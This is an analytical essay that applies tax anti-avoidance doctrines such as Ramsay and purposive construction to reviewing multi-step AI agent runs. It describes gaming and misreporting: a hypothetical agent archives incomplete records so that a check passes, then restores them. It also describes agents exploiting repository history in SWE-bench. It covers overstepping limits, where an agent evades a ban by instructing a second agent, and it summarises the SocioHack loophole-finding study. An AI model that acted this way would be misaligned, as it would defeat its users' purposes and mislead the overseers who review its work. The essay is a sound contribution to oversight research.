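# Step-transaction and composite-transaction doctrines applied to multi-step AI agent runs

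## What an agent's run has in common with a tax scheme

The step-transaction doctrine in the United States and the composite-transaction approach in Britain allow a court to treat a planned series of lawful acts as one transaction and tax its overall result. Judges developed both during the twentieth century, largely in response to schemes in which every document was valid and every payment took place, but which as a whole achieved nothing except a lower tax bill. AI agents raise a similar problem. An agent is an AI model that works on a task by running commands, editing files or sending messages, looking at the results and acting again. It can take a series of actions that a reviewer would approve one at a time but that together defeat the purpose of the task. Should the reviewer judge such a series step by step or as a whole?

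Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a customer database until an automatic check finds no record without an address. The agent has permission to archive records, restore them and run the check, because the staff who maintain the database do all of these things. It archives the 4,000 incomplete records, runs the check, which passes, and then restores the records. The agent had permission for every step, but the database still contains the same 4,000 incomplete records.

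### Runs, steps and gamed tasks

A run, which researchers also call a trajectory, consists of an agent's actions on one task, their results and any reasoning the agent writes down, in order. A step is one action in a run, or one legal act in a series, that a reviewer can describe and judge on its own. Each of the three steps in the database run looks harmless because it has an ordinary description that leaves out the other two.

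Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training or testing in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Usage is loose, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists specification gaming among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. The distinction is still useful because an agent working for a customer may have no score to raise and can still game its instructions. The database run is specification gaming in any setting, and it is also reward hacking if the check produces a score in training or testing.

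Wang and colleagues also give a formal version. Let r⋆(x, y) be the value that developers place on an output y in a situation x, and let r̃(x, y) be the measurable reward that stands in for it. They call the difference, Δ(x, y) = r⋆(x, y) − r̃(x, y), the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when training pushes a model towards outputs that raise r̃ and lower r⋆.

The assessment of an agent's run depends a good deal on what the reviewer scores. If the reviewer scores every step separately and adds up the scores, a run can earn full marks at each step even though the whole run is worth nothing. Scoring only the final result is no safer because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an evaluator that ignores the intermediate stages gives the same mark to honest work and to a shortcut with the same visible result. Judging a run as a whole therefore requires reading the steps together with the result,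 which is more demanding than scoring either alone.

The problem grows as agents take on longer work. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually half the time. The horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes for an agent built on GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

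A time horizon measures a task's difficulty rather than its number of steps, and METR notes that agents usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them up. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what the agent has already tried. The tasks that are getting longer are therefore the ones whose steps depend on one another, and a reviewer who sees one step at a time misses the most in those runs.

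METR already reviews whole runs. An evaluation involves roughly 1,000 of them, and language models, keyword searches and staff flag those that may contain reward hacks. Several people then check the flagged runs. Tax law might contribute a disciplined way to decide whether the steps of a suspicious run should be treated as one.

### The tax vocabulary and the starting rule

In the *Ramsay* case, the House of Lords (1981), then Britain's highest court, summarised the Finance Act 1965 as taxing gains less allowable losses arising from disposals. A disposal is a sale of an asset or some other way of parting with it. The owner makes a gain if the asset fetches more than it cost and a loss if it fetches less. A gain is chargeable if the tax applies to it and exempt if it does not. A loss is allowable if the taxpayer may subtract it from chargeable gains.

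Those definitions make schemes possible. Anyone who can produce a gain and a loss of the same size, and arrange for the gain to be exempt and the loss allowable, gets a deduction without becoming any poorer.

Tax lawyers also separate a sham from a genuine act. A sham is presented as one thing but is in fact another, such as a hire-purchase agreement presented as a lease. A genuine act is legally what it is presented as, even if it was not sensible or had no commercial point. The distinction applies easily to agents. If the agent in the database example had reported a check that it never ran, the report would have been a sham, and a reviewer could have caught it by looking at that step alone. Moving the records was genuine, because they did go into the archive and the check did pass.

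The starting rule for genuine acts in Britain comes from the Duke of Westminster's case, reported in 1936. The Duke signed deeds promising yearly sums to his household staff, who were expected to accept them in place of most of their wages. For surtax, he could deduct payments under such deeds from his income, but not wages. The tax authorities argued that the payments were wages in substance. A majority of the House of Lords disagreed, holding that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax and that a court must treat a genuine act as what it legally is.

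The American starting point, *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), took the opposite approach. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares she wanted to sell. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, the company used the statute's corporate reorganisation provisions to transfer them to a new company, which dissolved within days and passed the shares to her. Each step matched the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court agreed that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by lawful means, but held that this was not the kind of reorganisation the statute meant, because the new company's only business was to pass the shares to Gregory.

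### The Ramsay scheme, step by step

W. T. Ramsay Ltd was a farming company. In the accounting year that ended in May 1973 it sold the freehold of its farm and made a chargeable gain of £187,977. It then bought a ready-made scheme from a firm that specialised in producing tax losses. A customer had only to state the size of the gain, and the promoters filled in the figures. The published report of *W.T. Ramsay Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1981) gives the steps in order:

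1. Ramsay acquired all the shares in Caithmead Ltd, a newly formed investment company, at a cost of £185,034.
2. Ramsay made two loans to Caithmead, L.1 and L.2, of £218,750 each. Both paid 11 per cent interest and had terms of 30 and 31 years. If Caithmead went into liquidation it had to repay early, at face value or market value, whichever was higher. The lender could, once only, lower the interest rate on one loan and raise the rate on the other to match.
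3. Caithmead bought a second new company for £394,663.
4. Ramsay cut the rate on L.1 to zero and raised the rate on L.2 to 22 per cent. L.2 became much more valuable, and Ramsay sold it for £391,481.
5. The buyer resold L.2 to Caithmead's new subsidiary for £394,673.
6. The subsidiary went into liquidation. Caithmead, as its owner, became entitled to a debt that Caithmead itself owed, and the debt disappeared.
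7. Caithmead went into liquidation and repaid L.1 at face value. Ramsay sold its Caithmead shares to an outsider for £9,387.

The loans dated from 23 February 1973, and Caithmead went into liquidation on 9 March. Its shares had lost nearly all their value because Caithmead had in effect paid, through its subsidiary, the raised price for its own debt. Value had moved out of the shares and into L.2, and Ramsay owned both. Leaving aside interest and fees, its position was this:

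| Asset | Paid by Ramsay | Received by Ramsay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in Caithmead | £185,034 | £9,387 | loss of £175,647 |
| Loan L.1 | £218,750 | £218,750 | nil |
| Loan L.2 | £218,750 | £391,481 | gain of £172,731 |
| Total | £622,534 | £619,618 | loss of £2,916 |

More than £600,000 went out and almost all of it came back. For tax purposes, Ramsay wanted to count only the first row. The Act exempted an original creditor's gain on the sale of a simple debt, and Ramsay claimed that L.2 was such a debt. If the gain was exempt, Ramsay could set the loss of £175,647 against the profit on the farm, leaving £12,330 to be taxed.

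A finance house lent Ramsay all the money it needed for the loans, on terms that guaranteed repayment from the proceeds. Lord Fraser, one of the five judges, described the money as staying inside a closed circuit from which it could not escape. In their letter, the tax consultants called the plan a pure tax avoidance scheme and told the client it was certain to lose the cost of taking part. They also stressed that every transaction would be genuine, and the Special Commissioners, the tribunal that found the facts, accepted that they were.

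### Why genuine steps could still count as one transaction

The Special Commissioners had held that each step should be taken at face value, which made the loss on the shares real. Lord Wilberforce, who gave the leading speech in the House of Lords, rejected that approach without overturning anything decided in the Duke of Westminster's favour. He first restated the existing law. Tax requires clear words in a statute, although a court may read those words in the light of their context and purpose. A wish to avoid tax does not make a transaction invalid. If a transaction is genuine, a court cannot look behind it for a supposed underlying substance.

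His next point, the one that matters for agents, is that the Westminster rule obliges a court to accept a genuine transaction but not to look at it "in blinkers, isolated from any context to which it properly belongs". Before it can apply a tax, a court has to find out what the relevant transaction is. It may be a single act or, if the parties meant a series of acts to operate together, the whole series, which tax lawyers call a composite transaction. On this reasoning the court does not prefer substance to form, because it considers the steps together without denying that any of them took place or had its ordinary legal effect.

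On this approach, Ramsay had no loss to claim. The loss on the shares could not occur without the gain on L.2, and Ramsay would never have entered the scheme otherwise. Lord Wilberforce thought it wrong to pick out the one step that showed a loss when that loss only mirrored the gain. Looking at the scheme as a whole, he found neither gain nor loss. He tied this conclusion to Parliament's purpose in creating the tax, which was meant to work in the real world and to fall on real gains less real losses. No contract bound the promoters to finish the scheme, but it was enough that everyone expected them to and that in practice there was no likelihood that they would not.

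A companion appeal makes the same point more simply. Mr Rawling, who had made gains of £355,094, paid £543,600 for the right to a trust fund's capital at a later date. The trustee then moved £315,000 of the fund into a second trust in which Rawling held the same kind of right, and Rawling sold his interest in what remained for £231,130. He claimed a loss of more than £312,000. Lord Russell asked what would have happened in the opposite order. If Rawling had sold his interest in the smaller part before the trustee moved the £315,000, nobody could have suggested that he had lost anything. His real loss was about £370, apart from fees and interest. Imagining the steps in a different order looks useful for reviewing agents too. If the agent in the database example had run the check before it archived the records, the check would have failed, but the database would have ended up the same.

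Considering a scheme as a whole does not always hurt the taxpayer. Lord Wilberforce discussed *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Plummer*, in which a capital sum also moved in a planned circle. The judges agreed that they could consider all the arrangements together, and a majority still found for the taxpayer because the arrangements had commercial reality. One side paid a capital sum, the other promised annual payments, and each took on some risk. Choosing what to examine is therefore separate from deciding the outcome. A reviewer who reads an agent's run as a whole may well find that an odd step had a good reason that they could not see by looking at the step alone.

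Ramsay's lawyers had a serious argument that Parliament, rather than the courts, should close the gap when a scheme slips through the words of a statute. Parliament had passed broad anti-avoidance provisions for other taxes but none for capital gains, which suggested that it meant to deal with these schemes one at a time, by what the judgment calls "hole and plug" methods. It had since passed a measure against shifting value from one asset to another. Lord Wilberforce replied that tax planners kept improving their techniques and that courts did not have to stand still. If courts did, other taxpayers would bear the loss or Parliament would spend its time closing gaps. In his view, working out what a transaction was and relating it to existing law was an ordinary part of the court's job.

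Developers of agents face much the same choice. They can forbid archiving before a check, then forbid whatever trick comes next, or they can have a reviewer judge the whole run. Specific bans are clearer and are probably the better tool when a developer can foresee the trick. They work poorly against combinations of permitted actions, because the number of combinations rises very quickly with the length of the run.

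Ramsay would have lost even without the whole-series approach, which limits the weight of *Ramsay* as evidence for it. Lord Wilberforce and Lord Fraser also held that L.2 was not a simple debt, because it had a long fixed term, paid interest and could be sold like an investment. The gain on it was therefore chargeable, and the scheme failed on a close reading of a single step. The Court of Appeal had already decided the case on that narrow ground. But the other three judges agreed with the wider reasoning, and that reasoning lasted. The House soon applied it in *Furniss v Dawson*. ACCA's *Furniss v Dawson*, a summary from the accountancy body, explains that the sellers of two family companies had passed their shares through an Isle of Man company on the way to the buyer. Later judges have treated *Ramsay* as ordinary interpretation of statutes, though Mondaq's *RBC from the island of literal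 interpretation to the continental shelf* reports that the Supreme Court was still divided in 2025 over when and how it applies.

### From taxpayers to agents

Courts developed these doctrines for taxpayers. No published work appears to apply them to AI agents' runs, so doing so is an inference, each part of which needs its own argument. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes the nearest general proposal, which is to adapt methods of legal interpretation, including reading a rule by its purpose, to guide how AI systems reason and decide. It focuses mainly on the AI system's own reasoning. The tax cases seem easier to use later, when a person or a monitoring program assesses a finished run.

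The database example closely resembles *Ramsay*. The archived records went out and came back, like the borrowed money, and each step was genuine. The only lasting product was a favourable result under a rule, which the agent could obtain only by having the rule applied at the one moment when it looked satisfied. A reviewer who followed Lord Wilberforce would accept that the check passed but deny that it was the kind of pass the company had asked for.

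In some respects, the agent's case is weaker than the taxpayer's. The Westminster rule protects citizens, who are entitled to know what they owe and to keep the rest. An agent has no comparable entitlement against the person who gave it the task, and a company that asks for a repaired database has not agreed to let the agent do as little as the wording allows. That removes one reason for reading steps separately, but a reviewer free to look for hidden substance could still condemn almost any run, because honest work often takes indirect routes. An engineer might well move 4,000 records aside, repair them in the archive and put them back, and the list of actions would look much the same until somebody opened the records.

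It is harder to find evidence of a plan in an agent's run than in *Ramsay*, where the promoters had written the plan down and sold it. An agent may write out its reasoning, or it may follow a pattern that training rewarded and never state a plan. Kolt and colleagues caution that legal concepts built around humans, including intent, do not necessarily suit AI systems. Any test that relies on what the parties intended will need to replace intent with something a reviewer can observe.

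The remedy transfers more easily. The House of Lords taxed Ramsay on the gain the company had really made, as if the scheme had produced neither gain nor loss, without punishing it for avoiding tax. The equivalent for an agent is to credit the run with the work it actually did, which in the database example is none. This makes sense even if no one can show that the agent was at fault.

A judge applying these doctrines to an agent's run would first ask what the task was for, then whether the agent took its steps as parts of one plan, and then how far the steps depended on one another. The judge would then disregard any step whose only purpose was to change how the rule applied to the result, and apply the terms of the task to the remaining transaction.

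## Working out what the rule or the task is for

A judge needs to know what a rule is for before deciding which facts matter. In *Ramsay*, the House of Lords looked at the whole scheme because it took "loss" in the tax Act to mean a real loss. If the Act had charged a fixed fee for every transfer of shares, the judges would have counted the transfers and had no reason to look at the whole scheme.

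British courts took about twenty years to settle on this explanation. At first, many tax lawyers treated *Ramsay* as a special rule against avoidance, under which a court removed any step without a commercial purpose from a scheme planned in advance. Courts now hold that *Ramsay* brought tax law into line with the way they read other statutes. They use purposive construction, which means they read a provision in light of its purpose and then ask whether the facts fall within it. A special rule would defeat every artificial scheme, but purposive construction lets some succeed because the provision they rely on covers them.

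### From a rule against schemes to a way of reading

Westmoreland Investments, a property company, won a case of this kind in 2001. It owed about £70 million to its owner, the Electricity Supply Pension Scheme, and the journal Taxation (2001) reported that over £40 million was unpaid interest. The company could not deduct the interest from its taxable income until it paid, so the pension scheme lent it more money, which it used to pay the scheme the interest. According to the Law Gazette, the loan's only purpose was to make the payment possible and create the deduction.

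In *MacNiven v Westmoreland Investments Ltd* (2001), money went round in a planned circle for the sake of a tax result, much as in *Ramsay*, but the Revenue lost in the House of Lords. The statute gave a deduction for interest that a company had paid, and Westmoreland had paid it. The company no longer owed the interest, although it now owed a new loan. Lord Nicholls thought the Revenue's real complaint was that the pension scheme receiving the interest was exempt from tax and could reclaim the tax Westmoreland had deducted. He replied that the meaning of "payment" could not depend on the creditor's tax status.

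*Westmoreland* also distinguished commercial concepts, such as loss, from purely legal ones. Later judges accepted the distinction as a fair generalisation but refused to decide cases by it. Sorting a statute's words into these two groups would let judges decide quickly whether to look at the economic result or stick to the legal form, but it skips the work of finding out what a particular provision means.

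In *Barclays Mercantile v Mawson* (2004), which the taxpayer also won, Lord Nicholls gave a single opinion for the whole committee of judges and reduced the method to a question in two parts. The UK Supreme Court's *UBS AG v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2016) adopted the same question:

1. What kind of transaction does the provision cover, when the court reads it for its purpose?
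2. Does the actual transaction, viewed realistically, fit that description?

A court can go back and forth between the two parts, since the facts of a case often expose an unnoticed ambiguity in the rule. Lord Reed, who wrote the *UBS* judgment, gave the word "realistically" a narrower meaning than permission to ignore legal form. A judge may disregard a fact only if it is irrelevant to the provision. If the provision concerns the overall economic result of linked transactions, as in *Ramsay*, the judge looks at that result. The surrounding steps are unlikely to matter when the provision concerns one specific transaction, such as Westmoreland's payment of interest.

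In *UBS*, the court had to find a purpose that the statute did not state. Employees normally owe income tax on shares they receive as pay. The statute postponed the tax on shares that an employee might lose under some condition, if the condition also lowered their value. When the condition ended, a further exemption could remove the tax altogether.

UBS put £91.88 million of bonus money into a new Jersey company and gave the company's shares to 426 employees. If the FTSE 100 index closed more than 6.5 per cent above its starting level during the next three weeks, the employees would have to sell their shares at 90 per cent of market value. The chance of a forced sale was between 6 and 12 per cent, and the company bought options that would have covered nearly all the loss. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals first and finds the facts, estimated that each employee ran a 10 per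 cent risk of losing 0.8 per cent of the bonus to escape a 41 per cent tax charge.

The condition fitted the wording of the exemption, and the Court of Appeal thought this was enough. The banks' lawyers pointed out that the Act was long and detailed, that it nowhere excluded conditions invented for tax reasons, and that Parliament had dealt expressly with other kinds of avoidance in neighbouring chapters. Lord Reed called these arguments forceful but found a purpose in the history of the legislation. Employers often attach conditions to shares so that staff have to perform well to keep them, and nobody can value such shares properly until the condition ends. Parliament had therefore decided to wait until then to tax them. It also wanted to encourage employees to own shares in the companies they worked for, and to stop people exploiting the delay. An arbitrary bet on a share index served none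 of these aims, so the court read the exemption as covering only conditions with a business or commercial purpose.

The neighbouring chapters did not change this. The nearest one dealt with schemes that reduced the value of shares, not with whether the shares qualified for the exemption.

Deutsche Bank ran a similar scheme, and the court decided the two cases together. Its employees would lose their shares if they resigned or committed misconduct within about eight weeks. Clauses like this often have a good commercial reason, but here the period was very short and the employees largely controlled whether the condition took effect. A reviewer therefore can't tell whether a step is genuine in the relevant sense from its type alone.

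The Revenue won only in part. The court rejected its argument that the employees had really received cash, because they had received shares whose value depended on the companies' investments. The employees owed tax on the value of those shares. Finding the purpose of one provision did not entitle the court to recharacterize the rest of the transaction.

### A formula read for its purpose: the gilt-strip scheme

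Arguing from purpose is harder when a statute defines something by a formula, because a formula seems to leave nothing to interpret. The taxpayer in *Watts v Commissioners for HM Revenue and Customs* (Court of Appeal, 2025) relied mainly on this point.

A gilt is a British government bond, and a gilt strip is the right to one of its payments, which investors can trade separately. The law gave income tax relief for losses on strips and defined the loss as what the taxpayer had paid for the strip minus "the amount payable on the transfer" when the taxpayer passed it on. In November 2003 Timothy Watts borrowed £1.5 million and bought a strip on which the government was due to pay £1,504,212 a month later. Before the payment was due, he carried out a scheme for which the accountancy firm Grant Thornton charged £75,000 plus VAT. He granted a trust, of which he was a beneficiary, an option to buy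 the strip for about a tenth of its value. The trust paid heavily for the option and then sold it to Investec Bank, which used it to buy the strip.

| Payment | Paid by | Received by | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the strip | Watts | seller | £1,500,000 |
| Grant of the option | trust | Watts | £1,338,749 |
| Sale of the option | Investec | trust | £1,347,049 |
| Exercise of the option | Investec | Watts | £150,400 |

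Watts put only the last payment into the formula. He had paid £1,500,000 and the amount payable on the transfer was £150,400, so he claimed a loss of £1,349,600. But Investec had paid £1,497,449 in total to get the strip, nearly as much as Watts had paid.

Lord Justice Miles, with whom the other two judges agreed, first worked out what the relief was for. The provision dealt with a recognised kind of traded security and the sums people pay and receive for it, which suggested that Parliament had real losses in mind. He saw some force in the point that Parliament had used a formula, but said a court has to interpret the inputs to a formula just as it interprets any other words. Investec could not exercise the option without first buying it, and the parties had fixed both prices beforehand. Both payments were therefore part of the amount payable on the transfer. On the figures in the table,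 that leaves a loss of £2,551. The First-tier Tribunal had allowed £6,300, and the Court of Appeal left its decision in place.

Watts's lawyer argued that a sum payable "on" the transfer was narrower than a sum payable "for" it and could include only the price of exercising the option. But she accepted that the money did not have to change hands at the moment of transfer, so the word "on" by itself gave her argument little support. Lord Justice Miles thought the word took its meaning from the words around it. He also doubted that Parliament had meant to let people create a loss simply by dividing a price into instalments and attaching most of it to an earlier step.

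An automatic check on an agent's work is also a formula with inputs. In the database example from the previous section, the reviewer can ask, by analogy with *Watts*, which records the company wanted the check to count, without having to dispute the count itself. The 4,000 records that were briefly in the archive were obviously among them.

### Where purpose could not stretch the text

In two recent Supreme Court cases, the court refused to go further. In the UK Supreme Court's *Royal Bank of Canada v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2025), no one was trying to avoid tax. The bank had lent 540 million Canadian dollars to Sulpetro, a Canadian oil company whose British subsidiary held a government licence to work part of the Buchan oil field in the North Sea. As the court summarised the arrangement, Sulpetro provided all the money and expertise and received all of the subsidiary's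 oil. In 1986 Sulpetro sold the business to BP, which promised further payments whenever oil cost more than about 20 US dollars a barrel. Sulpetro could not repay its loan, and the right to those payments eventually passed to the bank.

A treaty between Britain and Canada allowed Britain to tax payments made in return for "the working of, or the right to work" natural resources in Britain. Four of the five judges decided that Sulpetro had not sold BP a right to work the oil field, and Lord Briggs disagreed.

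Lady Rose wrote for the majority. The subsidiary held the licence and answered to the government for what happened under it. Sulpetro could require the subsidiary to extract oil, but a right to make someone else do the work is legally different from a right to do it oneself. The treaty's function supports her argument. It decides which of two countries may tax an income, not whether anyone should tax it, so both governments need a boundary they can identify. Lady Rose accepted that any boundary would separate some cases that looked economically alike. Ropes & Gray's *Substance, tax treaties and the UK Supreme Court* (2025) adds a useful test of the alternative, in which three investors each own a third of the subsidiary and hire a contractor to run the field. If a judge looked past the company with the licence, it would be unclear which of the others held the right to work the oil.

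Lord Briggs began with the reason for the treaty's wide definition, which is that some income is so closely connected with a country's land that it is fair for that country to have the first right to tax it. Sulpetro had paid every cost of the extraction, taken every risk and kept all the oil, while its subsidiary was a "risk-free puppet". In his view, Sulpetro had been working the field as of right and sold that position to BP. He thought it would be extraordinary if a company could defeat Britain's right to tax simply by having a wholly owned subsidiary hold the licence. He also insisted that the *Ramsay* approach applies to all legislation, whether or not anyone is avoiding tax.

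Lord Briggs seems to have the better description of what happened in the oil field. But the purpose he identifies, taxing income with a close connection to land, does not settle how close the connection has to be, and the treaty's words give an answer that both countries had agreed to. That probably favours the majority. The majority's view of *Ramsay* itself is less clear. Tax Journal's *Ramsay reined in* points out that Lady Rose mentioned it only twice, once to note that none of the parties thought it relevant and once to say that she was casting no doubt on it where it applied. If *Ramsay* is only the ordinary way to read a statute, judges should always apply it, even when nobody raises it.

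The UK Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs v HFFX LLP* (2026) deals more directly with the limits of purpose. HFFX was a partnership that devised strategies for currency trading. Each year it worked out a notional profit share for each partner. It allocated the first £100,000 and half of the rest to the partner, and the other half to a company that was also a member of the partnership. The company paid corporation tax, at a much lower rate than the partners' income tax, and invested the remainder. Over the next three years it passed the money to the partners. The company had real discretion over who received the money, and once a partner who left on bad terms lost his award to the others.

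The Revenue wanted to tax the partners on the deferred half in the year of the profit. The relevant section taxed each partner's share according to the firm's "profit-sharing arrangements during that period", which it defined as the partners' rights to share in the profits. The Revenue argued that the section was meant to tax partners on the commercial reality of how they divided their profits, and that in reality the money was theirs unless something unusual happened.

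Lord Sales, who gave the judgment, thought this purpose was too general and abstract and was not grounded in the words of the section. Everyone had to know during the year who owed tax on which part of the profit, so Parliament had based the tax on rights that existed in that year. The partners had no right to the deferred money during that year. He approved an earlier judge's statement that a court may give "right" a wider meaning than usual, but only if it can safely identify the statutory purpose and needs the wider meaning to keep that purpose from failing. The plan also had a commercial purpose, to keep and motivate staff, and no part of it existed only for tax reasons.

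The partners still paid income tax. The UK Supreme Court held that the deferred money, once they received it, fell under a different section that taxes income no other provision covers. Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v HFFX LLP* notes that changing the treatment of such plans is for Parliament, which had begun to do so in 2014.

*Watts* and *HFFX* differ partly in how precisely the judges could state the purpose. In *Watts*, "relief for real losses on strips" was specific enough to decide which payments to count, whereas "taxing commercial reality" in *HFFX* could justify almost any result the Revenue preferred. Similarly, a reviewer who says the purpose of an agent's task was "to be helpful" or "to do good work" has stated it too vaguely to show whether a particular step defeated it.

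### The predictability objection

The main objection to reading a rule for its purpose is that people need to know what the rule requires before they act, and a court that reads this way may reach a result that the words alone would not have suggested. The history of these cases gives the objection some support. In *Royal Bank of Canada*, two tribunals held that the bank owed the tax before two higher courts held that it did not. Judges still disagree. The Revenue asked the UK Supreme Court (2026) to consider whether a company's payment into an employee trust, or a loan in the same "prewired" series of steps, counted as earnings. The First-tier Tribunal had held that the payment was taxable, but the two courts above it had held that it was not.

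But literal reading is less predictable than the objection assumes. In *UBS*, the scheme worked on a literal reading only if the employees stood to receive less than market value in a forced sale, with market value calculated as if there were no forced-sale clause. The First-tier Tribunal thought the calculation should also ignore the options bought to cancel the clause's effect. The Upper Tribunal thought it should include them. Both tribunals were reading the same words closely, and the tax depended on which was right.

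The uncertainty also affects some people more than others. Someone who sells a bond for nearly what it cost, and arranges the paperwork to show a loss of £1.3 million, can foresee that a judge may not accept the loss. The objection is much stronger for someone who makes an ordinary transaction without any scheme, like the bank that took over Sulpetro's payments. Perhaps that is why the Supreme Court kept close to the wording in that case. On the whole, courts have answered the objection by limiting purposive construction. A judge should take the purpose from the provision and its background, and should read precise legal terms more widely only if the purpose is clear enough to justify it.

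An agent has no personal interest in knowing its liabilities in advance, which removes much of the moral force of the objection. The objection keeps some practical force, because a developer who trains a model on reviewers' verdicts needs those verdicts to be consistent, and a company that uses an agent wants to be able to predict what it will do. An agent can also often ask the person who set the task what they want before it takes a step it is unsure about, an option Watts lacked once his scheme was complete.

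### Whose purpose governs an agent's task

Courts speak of Parliament's purpose as if Parliament were a single author, but an agent's task may have several authors. A developer trains the model and limits what it may do, a user makes a request, and in a test an evaluator designs the task to measure an ability. The tax cases give no rule for choosing whose purpose counts, so the choice has to depend on why the run is being reviewed.

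In a 2025 account of cheating on evaluations, NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the instructions did not forbid it and regardless of what the model understood. NIST's reason is that an evaluation is useful only if it measures what the evaluator wanted to measure. It treats a model's readiness to break the spirit of a user's instructions as a separate and important issue.

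One of its examples shows that the same actions can suit one purpose and not another. SWE-bench Verified is a test in which agents repair faults in real software projects. Some agents searched the project's stored history and found information about later versions of the code. This ruined the measurement for the evaluator, who wanted to know whether the agent could work out a repair. A user with the same fault in a real project might be delighted that the agent had found an existing repair and saved an hour of work.

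It seems best to judge a run by the purpose of the person whose question the reviewer is trying to answer. The evaluator's purpose governs if the question is whether a score is meaningful, and this includes parts of the purpose that the agent had no way to discover. The customer's purpose governs if the customer wants to know whether the agent did the job. If a developer is deciding whether to reward the run in training, the developer's purpose governs, because the reward is supposed to represent what the developer values. The same run can therefore pass one of these reviews and fail another without contradiction.

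A reviewer who wants to say that the agent gamed its task, and not merely that the test failed, should rely only on what the agent could have known. In *UBS*, the court inferred a purpose from the problem that Parliament had been trying to solve. A reviewer can likewise look beyond the wording of the request to earlier messages, the project's documentation and the evident reason for a check. But the reviewer should not blame the agent for missing a wish that the user never expressed and that nothing in the context suggested.

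The user's purpose can also conflict with the developer's limits. Suppose a user urgently needs a report and the only quick way to produce it is to bypass an access restriction. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above completing a task, so a model has to fail the task rather than work around the rules. This ranking is sensible. The user's purpose determines what would count as success, but it does not widen the agent's permissions.

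Those permissions also need a purposive reading. Suppose the developer forbids an agent to change a live database, and the agent instructs a second agent to make the change. On the majority's reasoning in *Royal Bank of Canada*, telling another to do something differs from doing it oneself. Lord Briggs's reasoning looks more suitable here. The law gives a subsidiary its own rights and duties, and the British government had dealt with Sulpetro's subsidiary on that basis. A second agent acting on the first one's orders normally has no such independent standing. The ban's purpose, which is to protect the database from unapproved changes by any agent, is also easy to identify with confidence.

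### Patching the wording instead

A developer who distrusts arguments about purpose could try to improve the wording until no loophole remains. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems: 32 reproduce real regulations as they stood before legislators or regulators closed a known loophole, 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and 20 move the planted loopholes into invented worlds.

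The model under training received the rules, the scoring method and a list of the patches added so far. It wrote a plan in ordinary language. A second model, the simulator, translated the plan into actions, worked out their effects and gave the outcome a score. The researchers then calculated the reward R for each plan as

R = η + q if η > 0, and R = 0 otherwise.

Here η is 0 if the plan breaks a patch or makes no sense, 0.5 if it is valid but does not beat the best earlier score, and 1 if it beats that score. The quantity q, between 0 and 1, ranks the plan's outcome against the other plans in its group. After each round, the system wrote a new patch for every successful loophole and added it to the list. The formula does not reward a plan for serving the purpose of the rules, and the prompts did not include an instruction to look for loopholes.

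On the 32 historical systems, the trained model rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the loopholes that real institutions later closed, and 90.85 per cent of the strategies it found matched one of those historical repairs. Each patch closed one route and changed which of the remaining routes worked best, and the model moved on to subtler loopholes that were harder to detect. This process closely resembles the "hole and plug" legislation that Ramsay's lawyers had defended, but it happens faster.

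The training may matter less than one would think from the headline figure. When Liu and colleagues sampled the same number of plans from the model without training it, the plans still covered 53.75 per cent of the historical loopholes, with a precision of 84.34 per cent. News reports and policy papers also discuss real loopholes, so the model may have learned about some of them in its earlier training. The planted and invented cases reduce this concern, but it still applies to the historical result.

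The simulation also has limits. No plan was tested with a real regulator, bank or court, and the simulator predicted outcomes using rules written in advance. Each plan was a single piece of text, so the experiment does not show an agent carrying out a long series of steps. An AI model also judged whether each plan matched a historical loophole. Its judgments agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, but the two people who first labelled the pairs agreed with each other on only 83.

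Even with these limits, the experiment is a reason not to rely on patches alone when training rewards a high score. It does not show that a reviewer who reads for purpose would do better, because the researchers did not compare the two. If that reviewer were an AI model, an agent might learn to write plans that only sounded faithful to the purpose. A patch also specifies exactly what the next agent must not do, which purposive review does not. A developer can review runs for purpose and turn the clearest failures into explicit rules.

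### When the purpose is unclear

Sometimes the instructions and their background fit more than one purpose. An agent that notices this during a run should ask which one is intended. If nobody is available to answer, it can look for an approach that satisfies every plausible purpose, or do the part of the work that is not in doubt and report what it left undone. It should not choose the reading that makes the check easiest to pass.

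Someone reviewing the run afterwards can't ask the agent to start again, but may not need to settle the purpose. In the database example, the company might have wanted complete customer records, or only a working list without unusable entries. The agent's run fails either way, because the company ended up with neither.

Now suppose the agent had left the 4,000 records in the archive and said so in its report. The company would have a clean list but still lack the addresses. If nothing in the instructions or their background showed which of these the company wanted, the reviewer should fall back on the ordinary meaning of the words, as the Supreme Court did in *HFFX*. The company had asked for a repair, and most people would not call setting a record aside repairing it, so the reviewer could fairly mark the task as incomplete. It would be much harder to call the run specification gaming, because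 the agent disclosed what it had done and one sensible reading of the task supported it. The company should then rewrite the instruction before giving it to another agent.

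## Showing that the steps were planned as one series

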